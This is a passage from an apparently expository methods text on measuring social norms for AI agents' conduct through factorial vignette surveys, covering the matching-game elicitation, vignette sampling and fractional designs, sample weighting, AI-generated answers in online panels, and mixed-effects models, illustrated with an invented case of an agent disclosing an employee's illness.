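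They tried the method on the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with a stranger who has no say. In the standard version, the decider starts with $10 and the stranger with nothing. In the other version, both start with $5, and the decider may give or take. Both versions allow the same eleven final divisions, from keeping everything to giving everything away. The 199 participants, recruited through three American universities, judged the game but did not play it.

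An equal split was the most appropriate action in both versions, with averages of 0.87 and 0.93. The ratings of the selfish divisions differed, however. Ending up with $8 scored −0.44 when the decider gave the stranger $2, and −0.67 when the decider took $3 from the stranger. Krupka and Weber therefore define a norm as the whole profile of ratings and not only its highest point. They model the appeal of an action *a* as

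u(a) = V(money from a) + γN(a)

where V is the value of the money, N(a) is the action's average appropriateness and γ is how much the person cares about the norm. Someone tempted to keep $8 compares what the extra $3 is worth with the drop in appropriateness from the equal split. That drop is 1.31 in the standard version and 1.60 in the taking version. The model thus predicts more equal splits when keeping more means taking, even though the best action is the same. The ratings helped to predict how other participants divided real money.

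### Whether the payment matters, and what people guess

Critics object that respondents could match each other without thinking about norms. If everyone expected the others to pick the first option, they would all pick it and get paid. Respondents may also get confused trying to guess what others will guess.

Fallucchi, Fromell and Nosenzo (2026), in *Incentivizing social norm elicitation*, tested the effect of the payment in three studies with 5,114 people in the UK. In the first study, all 1,105 participants were asked to match the most common rating, but only about half could earn £1 for each match. One vignette, about a doctor who ignores a beggar, mentioned an article saying that people consider ignoring beggars "very socially appropriate". The researchers included this as a possible focal point. Average ratings of the doctor's conduct were nearly identical with payment (0.29) and without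 it (0.28), so there was no sign that payment made people more likely to follow the cue. Payment also did not make participants more tolerant of a drug company that raised its price when demand grew.

This shows that payment did not make the cue more influential, but the cue may still have influenced both groups, since both read it and both were trying to match. Charness and colleagues describe more direct tests, in which researchers attached smiling or frowning faces to the answer options. The faces had no effect where the norm was clear and distorted answers somewhat where it was unclear, although a second study did not reproduce the distortion. The unclear cases are the relevant ones here, because few people have settled expectations about AI agents.

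Payment did reduce self-serving answers in the second study. Participants copied out ten strings of characters, then learned whether they had done better or worse than someone else. They rated how socially appropriate most people would find it to give a 50p bonus to the better performer. Without payment for matching, the average rating was 0.63 among those who would lose the bonus and 0.71 among those who would win it. With payment, both groups averaged 0.67. The effect is small. It is also somewhat uncertain, because the first 484 unpaid participants showed almost no bias, and the researchers recruited the paid and unpaid groups on different days instead of assigning payment at random. A third study, without payment, found that men's answers about gender norms did not depend on whether they saw a photograph of a male or a female researcher.

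A bigger problem is that many people misunderstand the task. In the first study, only 57 percent of the unpaid group and 60 percent of the paid group recognized that they were supposed to match others' answers rather than give their own opinion. In the second study, the figures were 61 and 72 percent. The researchers then told everyone the right answer, but surveys that don't check and correct respondents' understanding could be mixing personal judgments with perceived norms. This may not change the averages much when people's own judgments agree with the norms they perceive. König-Kersting (2024), in *On the robustness of social norm elicitation*, found that over 1,200 participants gave much the same pattern of answers whether they reported their own views without payment, guessed at other people's, or played the matching game. The study used the dictator game, in which most people favor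 an equal split and know that others do too.

*Measuring social norm variation across contexts* (Huffman, Kohno and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger difference between methods. In the study, 751 Americans rated either the giving or the taking version of the dictator game. Some gave their own rating of what is socially appropriate, some guessed the most common rating in that first group, and others played the matching game. With every method, taking was rated less appropriate than giving that led to the same final amounts. But the gap was largest in people's own ratings and smallest in the matching game, which about half of the players misunderstood at first. Uncertainty about what others will answer may blur distinctions people would otherwise make.

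People's own ratings also best predicted how participants in the original study divided real money. Charness and colleagues cite another comparison in which the matching game predicted behavior better than the other methods, so the ranking isn't settled. The matching game blurs the differences between contexts that a factorial survey is supposed to detect, which is a reason not to use it by default. However, Huffman and colleagues caution that people may give respectable answers about themselves when the topic is controversial.

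### A language model that divides money

In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) used the matching game to compare norms for people and for AI systems acting on their behalf. In September 2025 they showed a £10 dictator game to a representative UK sample of 1,153 people. About half read that a person divided the money, and the rest read that the person had delegated the task to a large language model. Everyone rated all eleven splits, from giving nothing to giving £10, and could earn 50p for matching the most common answer.

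An equal split was the most appropriate in both cases. Yet it averaged about 0.78 when a person made it and only 0.58 when the model did. Eight of the eleven splits were significantly less appropriate when the model made them:

| Amount given | Model's rating minus person's rating |
|---|---|
| £0 | −0.10 |
| £1 | −0.13 |
| £2 | −0.17 |
| £3 | −0.18 |
| £4 | −0.21 |
| £5 | −0.20 |
| £6 | −0.12 |
| £7 | −0.10 |
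| £8 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| £9 | −0.05 (not significant) |
| £10 | +0.07 (not significant) |

The paper's tables give inconsistent figures for the first value. One lists the difference as −0.010, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.152 to −0.049, which excludes that figure. The regression results put the difference at 0.10 in the person's favor, so −0.010 is a misprint for −0.10.

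A question such as "How much should the model give?" would probably have missed most of this. Half the money would have been the most common answer for both deciders, and the researchers might have concluded that the same norm applies to both. But respondents rated giving £4 as mildly appropriate for a person (about 0.18) and roughly neutral for the model (−0.03). The same could happen with Anna's illness. People might agree that both a human secretary and an agent should say "She is unwell", but be much less forgiving of the agent if it names the disease. An agent needs to know how bad the other replies are in case it can't find the best one.

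In October 2025, Niszczota and Antoniou asked 1,505 Americans about the ultimatum game, in which the first player offers the second a share of $10, and both get nothing if the second rejects it. Participants rated how appropriate it was to reject each possible offer. In one version both players were people, in another a model made the offer, and in the third a model decided whether to reject it.

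Participants judged rejection by a model about the same as rejection by a person. They seem to have accepted a model that enforces fairness more readily than one that divides the money. Rejecting offers of $0 to $3 scored between 0.06 and 0.11 lower when the model did it, but none of these differences was significant after correction for the number of tests. A small real difference is still possible, because the sample size was meant to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, compared with 0.2 in the first experiment, in the UK.

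Respondents rated it no more appropriate for a person to reject a low offer from the model than a low offer from another person. They rated rejecting offers above $5 as 0.12 to 0.17 points more appropriate when the model made them, though still inappropriate on average. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people don't want a model to be too generous with the money of the person it works for.

The wording allows another explanation of the UK results. In the vignette, the model itself "will receive £10", and the answer options list what "LLM A gets". Some participants may have pictured a program keeping money it has no use for, which would give them good reason to prefer that the stranger get it. This would also fit the finding that nearly twice as many people gave their highest rating to handing over the full £10 when the model was deciding. The American version with a model that could reject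 offers made clearer that the model was acting for a participant. The contrast between dividing and rejecting could therefore come partly from who seemed to own the money.

The instructions also told participants to answer "based on your opinions" while paying them for the most common answer, so the ratings mix personal judgments with perceived norms. The ratings concern money between strangers, so they don't measure whether people also hold an agent to a stricter standard when it passes on a diagnosis.

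### When to rely on what people think others think

Perceived norms are the better guide for conventions, because much of a convention's value comes from others expecting it. When an agent writes to a stranger on Anna's behalf, the stranger will judge her by the usual standards of politeness. If most people privately dislike formal greetings but believe that others expect them, an agent that drops the greeting may make Anna look rude. Perceived norms can also help when respondents have a personal stake. Managers asked how much they should be told about their staff might say they should be told a lot, and paying them to correctly predict the most common answer could reduce that bias.

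Answers from the matching game are a poor guide to what people think when people misjudge each other's views, as the colleagues in the gossiping office do. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance. Suppose that 80 of the 100 employees at Anna's company think an agent should not tell a manager someone's diagnosis, but 70 of the 100 believe that most of their colleagues don't mind. In the matching game, "appropriate" would be the most common answer, and those 70 would earn the bonus. An employee who knew what most colleagues thought and answered accordingly would miss the bonus. The payment rewards agreement with other people's guesses, so it cannot correct a mistake that they share.

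This risk is probably higher for AI agents than for older practices, because people have had few chances to see how others react to agents. Respondents who have never discussed the subject may assume that others agree with them.

A two-step procedure, introduced in 2009 by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri and the economist Erte Xiao, makes such mistakes visible. They first asked participants whether the decider in a dictator game should split the money about equally, then paid them for correctly guessing how many others had said yes. This procedure scores guesses against the views others reported, not against their guesses. Payment may be more useful in this version. Plaß, in *Variations in the Two-Step Norm Elicitation Procedure*, found that paying for guesses brought them significantly closer to the majority's real view.

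For a survey about agents, the simplest design is to ask one random group for personal judgments and pay another to guess the first group's answers. Using separate groups keeps respondents from adjusting their guesses to fit the judgments they have just given. If 80 percent of the first group object to naming Anna's disease and the second group guesses 30 percent, the personal judgments are the better target, because the harm from the disclosure falls on Anna regardless of what her colleagues believe about each other's views.

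## Sampling the vignettes and the people

Anna's case has only eight contexts, so every respondent can read all of them. With a few more recipients, purposes and conditions, a respondent can judge only a small part of the vignette universe, so researchers must choose which vignettes each person sees. They must also choose whom to ask, because sampling the wrong group may give the wrong norm.

### Ten thousand contexts and nine thousand ratings

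In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 300 American ChatGPT users when it is appropriate to share their ChatGPT conversations. The vignettes varied the recipient (seven levels, from a hospital to an insurance company), its location (three), the purpose (eight), which conversations it received (five), whether the user knew or had a say (three), whether the conversations were anonymous (two) and whether they still contained identifying details (two). These levels combine to give 10,080 vignettes.

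Each person judged 30 vignettes, which makes 9,000 ratings of appropriateness, or an average of 0.89 per vignette. If the draws were independent, nobody saw about 4,100 of the vignettes, and only one or two people saw most of the others.

Such a survey can still be informative, because each rating contributes to the estimate for every level in its vignette. For example, each recipient appeared in about 1,300 ratings. Tran and colleagues summarized the 10,080 contexts with a baseline and 23 main effects. The predicted rating of a context is the baseline plus the effects of its levels, whether or not anyone judged that context. For most contexts in such a survey, the rating is therefore inferred from a model and not observed.

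Appropriateness averaged 37.6 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral. In the baseline vignette, an American hospital receives all of a user's conversations to improve people's experience with AI, after asking for consent, anonymizing the text and removing identifying details. It scored 41. Leaving the user uninformed lowered the score by 4 points, leaving in identifying details by 2, and not anonymizing the text by 1.4. The other six recipients all scored within 1.3 points of the hospital, and none of the differences was significant. Purpose and type of conversation had no detectable effect either. Tran and colleagues also report no significant effect of location, but the size of that effect is unclear because the location rows in their table repeat the figures for two of the recipients, apparently by mistake.

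They emphasize asking users in advance, but users who only learned of the collection rated it just 0.4 points lower than users who had been asked for consent, a difference that chance could easily explain. The ratings suggest that people objected to not knowing, and that asking for consent made little further difference. The vignettes didn't mention whether the user had agreed.

The results for recipient and purpose are surprising, since both mattered a great deal in the earlier surveys of household devices. Too few ratings can't be the reason, because the estimates are precise enough that an average difference of more than about 3.5 points between the hospital and any other recipient is unlikely. Tran and colleagues suggest that users may object to sharing regardless of who receives the data. The effects might instead cancel out. For example, people might trust a hospital to assess their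 mental health but not to advertise to them, and a model with only main effects would miss this. Testing every interaction between two factors would have required estimating 209 more coefficients.

Respondents may also have skimmed. In a pilot, requiring people to spend at least five seconds on each vignette made the survey take noticeably longer, so many had presumably been spending less. The researchers then dropped the requirement. The factors always came in the same order, and the three that had an effect filled the last three sentences. About a quarter of the vignettes must also have described conversations as anonymized but still containing identifying information, which is close to a contradiction.

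Other questions in the survey are more relevant to agents. Respondents' average willingness to give a chatbot access to their email was 17 out of 100 in return for more personal answers, and 25 in return for a subscription worth $200 a month. Nearly half of the respondents had discussed their health with ChatGPT. An assistant like Anna's needs access to email, and people might be more willing to grant it to an agent that does their errands than in return for the better answers and premium features the survey offered.

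### How many ratings a context needs

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of people accept a particular disclosure, to within 5 percentage points. For a simple random sample, the number of ratings needed is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

where p is the true share, m is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95 percent confidence. The number is largest when opinion is evenly split. With p = 0.5 and m = 0.05, it comes to about 384. Measuring each context separately then requires:

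| Number of contexts | Ratings for a margin of 5 points in each |
|---|---|
| 8 | 3,072 |
| 32 | 12,288 |
| 10,080 | 3,870,720 |

For Anna's eight contexts, 384 people who each rate all eight would be enough. Tran and colleagues' vignette universe would need about 129,000 people rating 30 vignettes each, which would cost over half a million dollars at the $4 they paid each respondent.

Halving the margin quadruples the number of ratings needed, but contexts on which people mostly agree need fewer. If 90 percent reject a disclosure, about 138 ratings give the same margin of 5 points. A researcher could therefore run a small first round, then spend most of the budget on contexts that seem close to the line between acceptable and unacceptable.

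The formula assumes that each rating of a context comes from a different person. Pooling many ratings from the same people adds less information than the total suggests, because a strict respondent tends to be strict every time. If each person gives k ratings, and lasting differences between people account for a share r of the variance, then the ratings are worth roughly

total ratings / (1 + (k − 1)r)

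independent ones. With 9,000 ratings, 30 per person and an assumed r of 0.4, that is about 714. This matters for estimates of how acceptable sharing is overall. Comparisons between vignettes suffer much less, since the same person's strictness affects both sides.

### Random decks and fractions

The simplest way to make decks is to draw a new random set of vignettes for each respondent, as Tran and colleagues did. This covers as much of the vignette universe as possible. Researchers can instead draw a limited number of decks and give each to several people, which makes it easier to see how people differ over the same vignette. A common recommendation is that at least five people should judge each vignette, because a single rating may reflect the person who gave it rather than the vignette. Tran and colleagues would have needed 50,400 ratings to meet this recommendation.

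Random draws of vignettes have become less common. Treischl and Wolbring reviewed 441 publications for *Vignette Analysis*, a journal issue edited by Verneuer-Emre, Eifler and Dülmer (2022). Of the publications from 2000 to 2004, 71 percent used random draws, compared with 25 percent of those after 2014. In a small random draw, factors can be correlated by chance, which makes their effects hard to separate.

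Researchers can avoid this by choosing a fraction of the universe systematically, but a fraction has a cost of its own. Suppose that someone keeps only these four of Anna's eight vignettes and obtains the following invented averages, on a scale from −2 to 2:

| Whom the agent works for | Recipient | Purpose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Manager | Treatment | 0.5 |
| Anna | Doctor | Scheduling | 1.0 |
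| Employer | Manager | Scheduling | −0.5 |
| Employer | Doctor | Treatment | 1.0 |

The selection looks balanced because every level appears twice and no two factors are correlated. Treatment averages 0.75 and scheduling 0.25, so a medical purpose seems to add half a point.

But respondents may have ignored the purpose. Perhaps they don't mind either agent telling a doctor, and object to telling a manager only when the employer's agent does it. That interaction between the agent's loyalty and the recipient would produce the same four averages. Two effects are aliased when a design makes them impossible to tell apart, as it does here. Asking more people about the same four vignettes doesn't help, so the researcher needs to include at least some of the missing ones.

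Sampling a larger fraction of the possible vignettes causes fewer problems. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) showed 727 Americans one vignette each about a text written with AI and asked whether it was necessary to disclose the AI's part. They varied four features of the writing process, each high or low: whether the writer could have managed without AI, how much effort the writer made, how deliberately the writer steered the AI, and how much of its output went straight into the text. They used eight of the 16 possible combinations, and about 91 people saw each one.

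The statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, covers the same kind of half-fraction. Each main effect is aliased only with an interaction among the other three factors, which researchers can often assume is small. Fang and colleagues warn in a footnote that their main effects may be mixed up with two-factor interactions, which overstates the design's weakness. The two-factor interactions are instead aliased with each other in pairs. Researchers therefore can't tell from the data whether, for example, effort matters more when the writer couldn't have managed without AI or steering matters more when the output goes in unchanged. Fang and colleagues left these interactions out of their analysis.

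In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) used every combination of their factors. They asked 248 American office workers to imagine using AI for a task and then rate how far they would seek a colleague's help with it. The design crossed four types of task with three two-level factors, such as whether colleagues could see the exchange with the AI, which gave 32 contexts. Each worker judged eight of these, along with two vignettes without AI, on a schedule that spread the contexts evenly. This produced 1,969 ratings of the AI contexts, or about 62 for each. The ratings measure intentions rather than norms, but the design would suit a survey of norms.

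Chow and colleagues used all 32 contexts, so no effect is aliased with another and their data allow estimates of any interaction. The estimates for single contexts are rough, however, because a yes/no question with 62 answers has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. A full design is still usually the better compromise for norms about agents, which may depend on interactions such as the one between recipient and purpose. A researcher who can't run a full design with seven factors may learn more from a full design with four.

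### Letting a computer choose the vignettes

When factors have unequal numbers of levels, a neat fraction may not exist. Researchers can then have a computer search for a selection that keeps the factors as uncorrelated, and their levels as evenly represented, as possible. The usual measure of success is

D-efficiency = 100 × |X′X|^(1/p) / n

where n is the number of vignettes in the selection and p is the number of quantities to estimate, including the baseline. X is a table with a row for each vignette and a column for each quantity, with the levels coded as −1 and 1. The determinant |X′X| shrinks when the columns overlap. A perfectly balanced selection scores 100, and the usual minimum is 90.

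Removing the pairing of manager and treatment leaves six of Anna's vignettes. For these, |X′X| is 768 and p is 4, so the score is 88, just below the minimum. The four vignettes in the table above score 100, even though purpose is completely aliased with an interaction. This is because the score covers only the effects the researcher asked the program to estimate, which here are the main effects.

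The number of vignettes needed to estimate interactions depends on the design. In the issue edited by Verneuer-Emre and colleagues, Kleinewiese searched for the smallest good selections from a universe of 256 vignettes with four factors of four levels each. Sixteen vignettes were enough to estimate main effects alone, but estimating all two-factor interactions as well required 128. Doubling the universe by adding a two-level factor did not change either number.

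Kleinewiese also asked the software for designs in which no main effect would be aliased with a two-factor interaction, but some main effects were aliased this way in the designs it produced. Researchers should therefore check the list of aliased effects before collecting data rather than rely on the name of the design.

### Whom to ask

Most surveys about AI recruit from convenience panels, whose members have signed up to answer questions for money. Tran and colleagues used Connect, while Fang and colleagues and Chow and colleagues used Prolific. In a quota sample, researchers recruit set numbers of people by characteristics such as age and sex, often from the same panels. In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, for instance because researchers draw addresses at random from a national list. Of the publications that Treischl and Wolbring reviewed,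 47 percent used probability samples.

A convenience sample can be good enough for measuring the effect of a factor. Each vignette goes to a random subset of respondents, so a difference in ratings between vignettes is a real difference among those people. It holds for the population if everyone responds to the factor in about the same way. Convenience samples are less reliable for measuring how acceptable people find a vignette overall. Suppose that young and old people both rate a disclosure to the manager 2 points lower when the manager is merely curious, but that old people are stricter about everything. A panel of young people will then give the right effect, but its ratings will be too high for the population. An agent needs accurate overall ratings to decide whether a reply is acceptable.

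The margins of error calculated above cover only random sampling error, not differences between people who join a panel and people who don't, however large the sample is.

All three surveys also selected for familiarity with AI. Tran and colleagues required people to use ChatGPT at least monthly, and Fang and colleagues required an understanding of how AI can help with writing. Chow and colleagues admitted only people who used AI at work several times a week and did not distrust its reliability, safety or accuracy. They reasonably wanted respondents who could easily imagine the scenes. But people who distrust AI are among those most likely to object to what an agent does, so a survey that excludes them will tend to make agents look more acceptable than they are.

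People who use an agent have at least chosen it or accepted a job that involves it, but agents also affect many people who never had that choice. If a friend writes to Anna about his divorce, her agent reads the message, although he may not know the agent exists. Her clients receive the agent's replies, and her colleagues appear in its calendar entries. A survey of users may cover what agents are allowed to do with users' own information but miss what they are allowed to do with other people's.

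Fang and colleagues show how much position can matter. They randomly assigned participants to imagine reading the text or writing it. When all four features of the writing process were low, writers had about 80 percent lower odds than readers of considering disclosure necessary. According to the model, the gap nearly disappears if the writer steered the AI deliberately and the other three features stay low. The half-fraction can include only one of these combinations, so one of the two estimates is for a vignette that nobody read. Participants only imagined their positions, so people who have actually received an undisclosed AI message might differ from writers by more or less.

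For Anna's case, a researcher could separately sample users, non-users and people who deal with other people's agents, and report each group's answers. Estimating each group's view to within 5 percentage points takes about 384 people per group. Smaller groups with a special stake, such as people with a chronic illness, need just as many, but an ordinary sample may include only a few dozen of them. Comparing countries requires samples of this size for each group in each country.

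### Weighting the sample to match a population

If a sample contains the right groups in the wrong proportions, researchers can correct for this afterwards with poststratification. They divide the sample into groups whose share of the population they know, estimate the answer within each group, and average the estimates, weighting each by its group's share of the population.

Suppose that 240 of 300 respondents use AI every week and 60 do not, while in the population only 40 percent use it every week. Seventy percent of the users accept a disclosure, as do 40 percent of the others. The raw result is 64 percent acceptance. The weighted result is

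0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 40 = 52 percent

which makes a clear majority look like an even split. To get there, each non-user counts six times as much as each user, and this makes the result less precise. The 300 answers are now worth about 150 equally weighted ones, and the margin of error grows from under 6 points to 8.

Weighting can't correct for a group that is missing from the sample, as people who distrust AI are from Chow and colleagues' sample. It also assumes that the members of a group who took part resemble those who did not. A panel member who does surveys online every day but doesn't use AI may have little in common with a retired person who avoids computers, though both count as non-users.

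Researchers also need to know each group's share of the population. A census provides this for age, sex and education, but probably not for people whose messages somebody else's agent reads. Tran and colleagues' sample had higher proportions of men, Democrats and graduates than the country. Weighting could correct that, but it would help only to the extent that opinions about chatbots differ by sex, party and education. Weighting by many characteristics at once splits the sample into groups with one or two members each. Researchers then have to merge groups or use a model that estimates small groups partly from the others.

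### AI-generated answers in online panels

Panel members can use a chatbot to answer questions or an agent to complete the whole survey. If they do so in a survey about AI agents, the researcher may measure a model's output instead of people's views on how agents should behave.

The best evidence on how often online respondents use chatbots to complete studies is *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau et al., 2026). It compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific members who used ChatGPT every week with the times of 712,930 surveys and other studies they completed between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had helped with 1.00 percent of these submissions. The rate did not rise detectably over the period, and 5 percent of the members accounted for 64 percent of the cases.

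This is reassuring for most surveys on Prolific, but it is not a guarantee. Most of the workers also used other AI services, whose histories the researchers did not have. Prolific's optional detector for AI text checks only open-ended answers, but just over half of the affected submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which are what a factorial survey collects. The risk of losing payment is no deterrent either, because researchers paid for all 60 AI-assisted submissions that were known to have broken an explicit ban and had been approved or rejected.

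Higher figures are often percentages of people rather than of submissions. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a survey in which 34 percent of participants reported using language models for open-ended questions. Sehgal and colleagues found that 68 percent of the workers they observed had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, though these workers rarely did so.

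The choice of platform makes a large difference. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave 250 Americans a survey about privacy and drones and recorded their typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs. They suspected AI-written answers from fewer than 10 percent of participants on Prolific and more than 80 percent on Mechanical Turk, where Martin and Shilton had recruited a decade earlier. They could not confirm these suspicions. None of the 50 Prolific participants they asked not to use AI seemed to have used it. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced the use of AI but also lowered the quality of the answers.

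Estimates of how often AI agents complete surveys on their own disagree. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that between 6 and 41 percent of participants failed tests for AI agents, depending on which of seven platforms they came from. Among people tested in person, 2.4 percent failed. Phelim Bradley, the chief executive of Prolific, cites a comparison of 5,200 participants on ten platforms by the company's researchers. Outside Mechanical Turk, the researchers detected agents in at most 1 percent of cases, and those looked more like old-fashioned scripted bots.

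Prolific has an obvious interest in the lower figure, but in a trial its test caught all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. The trial doesn't show how well the test would catch an agent designed to evade it. Ordinary attention checks are no substitute, because agents now pass nearly all conventional quality checks, according to Lin's 2026 review *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*.

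Suppose that 40 percent of people accept a disclosure and that an AI system always accepts it. If 1 percent of the answers come from AI, measured acceptance will be 40.6 percent, a negligible error. If 41 percent do, it will be about 65 percent, and the researcher will report that most people approve of something that most people reject. It therefore makes sense to avoid the worst platforms, ask people not to use AI, and exclude workers with a record of suspicious answers across several studies, as Sehgal and colleagues recommend. Repeating a few of the vignettes in person would be a further check.

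### Language models as substitute respondents

Some researchers use language models as survey respondents. They describe a person to the model, such as a 52-year-old nurse from Ohio, and ask it to answer as that person would. With enough personas, a model could rate each of Tran and colleagues' 10,080 vignettes 384 times at a small fraction of the cost of asking people.

The ratings would have a small margin of error, but only as an estimate of what the model answers. If the model accepts a disclosure 15 percentage points more often than people do, an estimate of people's acceptance will be off by about 15 points whether it uses 400 answers or 3.9 million. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* cites studies in which models with personas gave answers that could pass as genuine. This is a weak test for the present purpose because it doesn't check how the answers are distributed.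 If people are split 60 to 40 over a disclosure and the model's personas are split 95 to 5, each answer could have come from a real person, but the survey would still understate how much people disagree.

Xu and Malkin review research that gives reason to expect such errors. It found that models' answers are less varied and more positive than people's, and that they match the opinions of many demographic groups poorly. The problem may be worse for questions about AI agents, since models have had less human opinion on that subject to learn from. Using a model's answers as the standard for judging models' conduct is also circular.

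Simulated respondents are more useful before the survey, for example to find ambiguous sentences or to guess which contexts people will rate near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable. Before using them to fill in ratings for contexts that nobody has rated, a researcher should test them on contexts that people have rated, without showing the model those ratings. The test should compare both the average and the spread of answers, separately for each group whose norms the survey is meant to measure.

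## Estimating a norm for each context

When every context has a few hundred answers, a researcher can estimate each norm by counting them. Suppose respondents say whether it is acceptable for the agent to name Anna's disease. The table shows invented approval rates and the rates a researcher would predict from the main effects alone.

| Whom the agent works for | Recipient | Purpose | Approval | Prediction from main effects |
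|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Doctor | Treatment | 90% | 75% |
| Anna | Doctor | Scheduling | 60% | 65% |
| Anna | Manager | Treatment | 20% | 35% |
| Anna | Manager | Scheduling | 30% | 25% |
| Employer | Doctor | Treatment | 60% | 55% |
| Employer | Doctor | Scheduling | 30% | 45% |
| Employer | Manager | Treatment | 10% | 15% |
| Employer | Manager | Scheduling | 20% | 5% |

Each prediction starts from the overall average approval of 40 percent. Approval averages 50 percent for Anna's agent and 30 percent for the employer's, so the prediction goes up 10 points for Anna's agent and down 10 for the employer's. It also goes up 20 points for the doctor or down 20 for the manager, and up 5 for treatment or down 5 for scheduling. For Anna's agent telling the manager for the sake of treatment, this gives 40 + 10 − 20 + 5 = 35 percent, but only 20 percent approve.

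Treatment raises approval by 10 points on average, but this average combines a 30-point rise when the doctor asks with a 10-point drop when the manager does, perhaps because people think an employee's treatment is none of a manager's business. An agent that had learned only that medical purposes make disclosure more acceptable would be more open with a manager who asked about treatment, when it should be less open.

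Predictions from the main effects alone are off by 15 points in four of the eight contexts, and asking more people would not help because the predictions leave out two interactions. The interaction between recipient and purpose adds 10 points when the doctor asks about treatment or the manager asks about scheduling, and subtracts 10 otherwise. The interaction between the agent's loyalty and the recipient adds 5 points when Anna's agent tells the doctor or the employer's agent tells the manager, and subtracts 5 otherwise. With both interactions included, the predictions match all eight rates exactly.

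Tran and colleagues tested whether people's attitudes to privacy changed the effects of consent and location. They did not test interactions between two features of the vignettes, so they could not have found a reversal like this one.

### A model for yes/no answers

Counting no longer works when there are hundreds of contexts with a few answers each, or when strict respondents happen to judge some contexts and lenient ones judge others. Researchers then fit a mixed model, which estimates the effects of the factors together with the differences between people and between vignettes. For yes/no answers in Anna's case, it could be

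log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = β₀ + β₁Aⱼ + β₂Rⱼ + β₃Pⱼ + β₄AⱼRⱼ + β₅AⱼPⱼ + β₆RⱼPⱼ + uᵢ + vⱼ

- pᵢⱼ is the probability that respondent i accepts vignette j. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which is 0 at 50 percent, about 2.2 at 90 percent and about −1.4 at 20 percent. Using it keeps predictions between 0 and 100 percent.
- Aⱼ is 1 if the agent works for Anna and 0 if it works for the employer. Rⱼ is 1 for the doctor and 0 for the manager. Pⱼ is 1 for treatment and 0 for scheduling.
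- β₀ is the log-odds of approval when A, R and P are all 0, which means that the employer's agent tells the manager in order to schedule a call.
- β₁, β₂ and β₃ are the effects of changing one feature from that starting point.
- β₄, β₅ and β₆ are the interactions. For instance, β₆ is the amount by which the effect of treatment changes when the doctor asks instead of the manager.
- uᵢ is the respondent's leniency. It is positive for someone who accepts more than most people do.
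- vⱼ is the amount by which vignette j is more or less acceptable than its factors predict.

The model treats u and v as draws from bell curves centered on zero, and estimates the spread of each curve, σᵤ and σᵥ. Statisticians call u and v random intercepts because each shifts all of one person's answers, or all the answers about one vignette, by the same amount.

Most researchers now allow for differences between respondents. In the issue edited by Verneuer-Emre and colleagues, Treischl and Wolbring looked at studies in which each respondent rated several vignettes. Of the studies from 2000 to 2004, 46 percent used a regression that treated all ratings as independent, compared with 5 percent from 2015 to 2018.

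The vignette intercept is easier to forget. The tutorial *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* warns that without it, a researcher may draw conclusions "valid only for the specific stimuli used". For example, people might accept telling a doctor about colitis for reasons specific to colitis. To check, the researcher could write several vignettes for each context, varying the illness and the employee. With only one vignette per context, v also absorbs any interaction that the equation leaves out.

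Eight vignettes are too few to estimate σᵥ, since the equation already has seven β's, but a larger survey can do it. *From "I have nothing to hide" to "It looks like stalking"* (Awasthi, Smolyak and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,405 Americans how comfortable they would be if, for example, a doctor used their detailed walking activity to monitor their wellness. The survey covered all 445 plausible combinations of recipient, purpose and kind of location data, with about 16 answers for each. The model had random intercepts for both respondents and vignettes.

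The coefficients are easy to misread. β₃ is the effect of treatment when the employer's agent tells the manager, not the main effect of treatment, and in this example it is negative. Interactions also depend on the scale. When the doctor asks, approval is 30 points higher for Anna's agent than for the employer's, whatever the purpose. The same difference is an odds ratio of 6 for treatment and 3.5 for scheduling, so loyalty and purpose interact in the model but not in percentage points. Predicted approval rates for each context are clearer than a table of coefficients.

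Even those predictions can be wrong if the researcher sets uᵢ to zero, because they then give the probability that a person of average leniency approves, not the share of the population that approves. If σᵤ is 2, that person has roughly a 97 percent chance of accepting a disclosure that 90 percent of people accept, and a 10 percent chance of accepting one that 20 percent accept. The researcher has to average the predictions over the distribution of leniency to estimate the population shares.

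### When people weigh a factor differently

With only a random intercept, the model allows some respondents to be stricter than others, but a change of purpose shifts everyone's log-odds equally. The effect may vary, because some respondents may think a manager who wants to arrange treatment is being kind, while others think the manager is prying. The researcher can allow for this by adding a term bᵢPⱼ to the equation, where the random slope bᵢ is the amount by which respondent i's weight for treatment differs from the average.

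People differ in this way on other topics. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) reanalyzed a survey about which immigrants to admit and sorted the respondents into groups by how they weighed the immigrants' characteristics. The original study had reported a significant penalty for coming from Iraq in the sample as a whole. When the respondents were sorted into two groups, a significant penalty appeared in one of them.

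Leaving out a slope that varies makes the average effect look more certain than it is. Suppose N people each rate k vignettes from 0 to 100, half of them with each purpose. The margin of error for the average effect of purpose is then about

1.96 × √((τ² + 4σ²/k) / N)

where τ is the standard deviation of the effect between people and σ is the standard deviation of a person's ratings around his or her own pattern. With 100 people, 30 vignettes each, τ = 20 and σ = 25, the margin is 4.3 points. A model with only a random intercept would report about 2 points, because it treats the 3,000 ratings as 3,000 separate pieces of evidence about purpose, although they come from only 100 people. Doubling the number of vignettes per person would reduce the true margin only to 4.1 points, while doubling the number of people would reduce it to 3.0.

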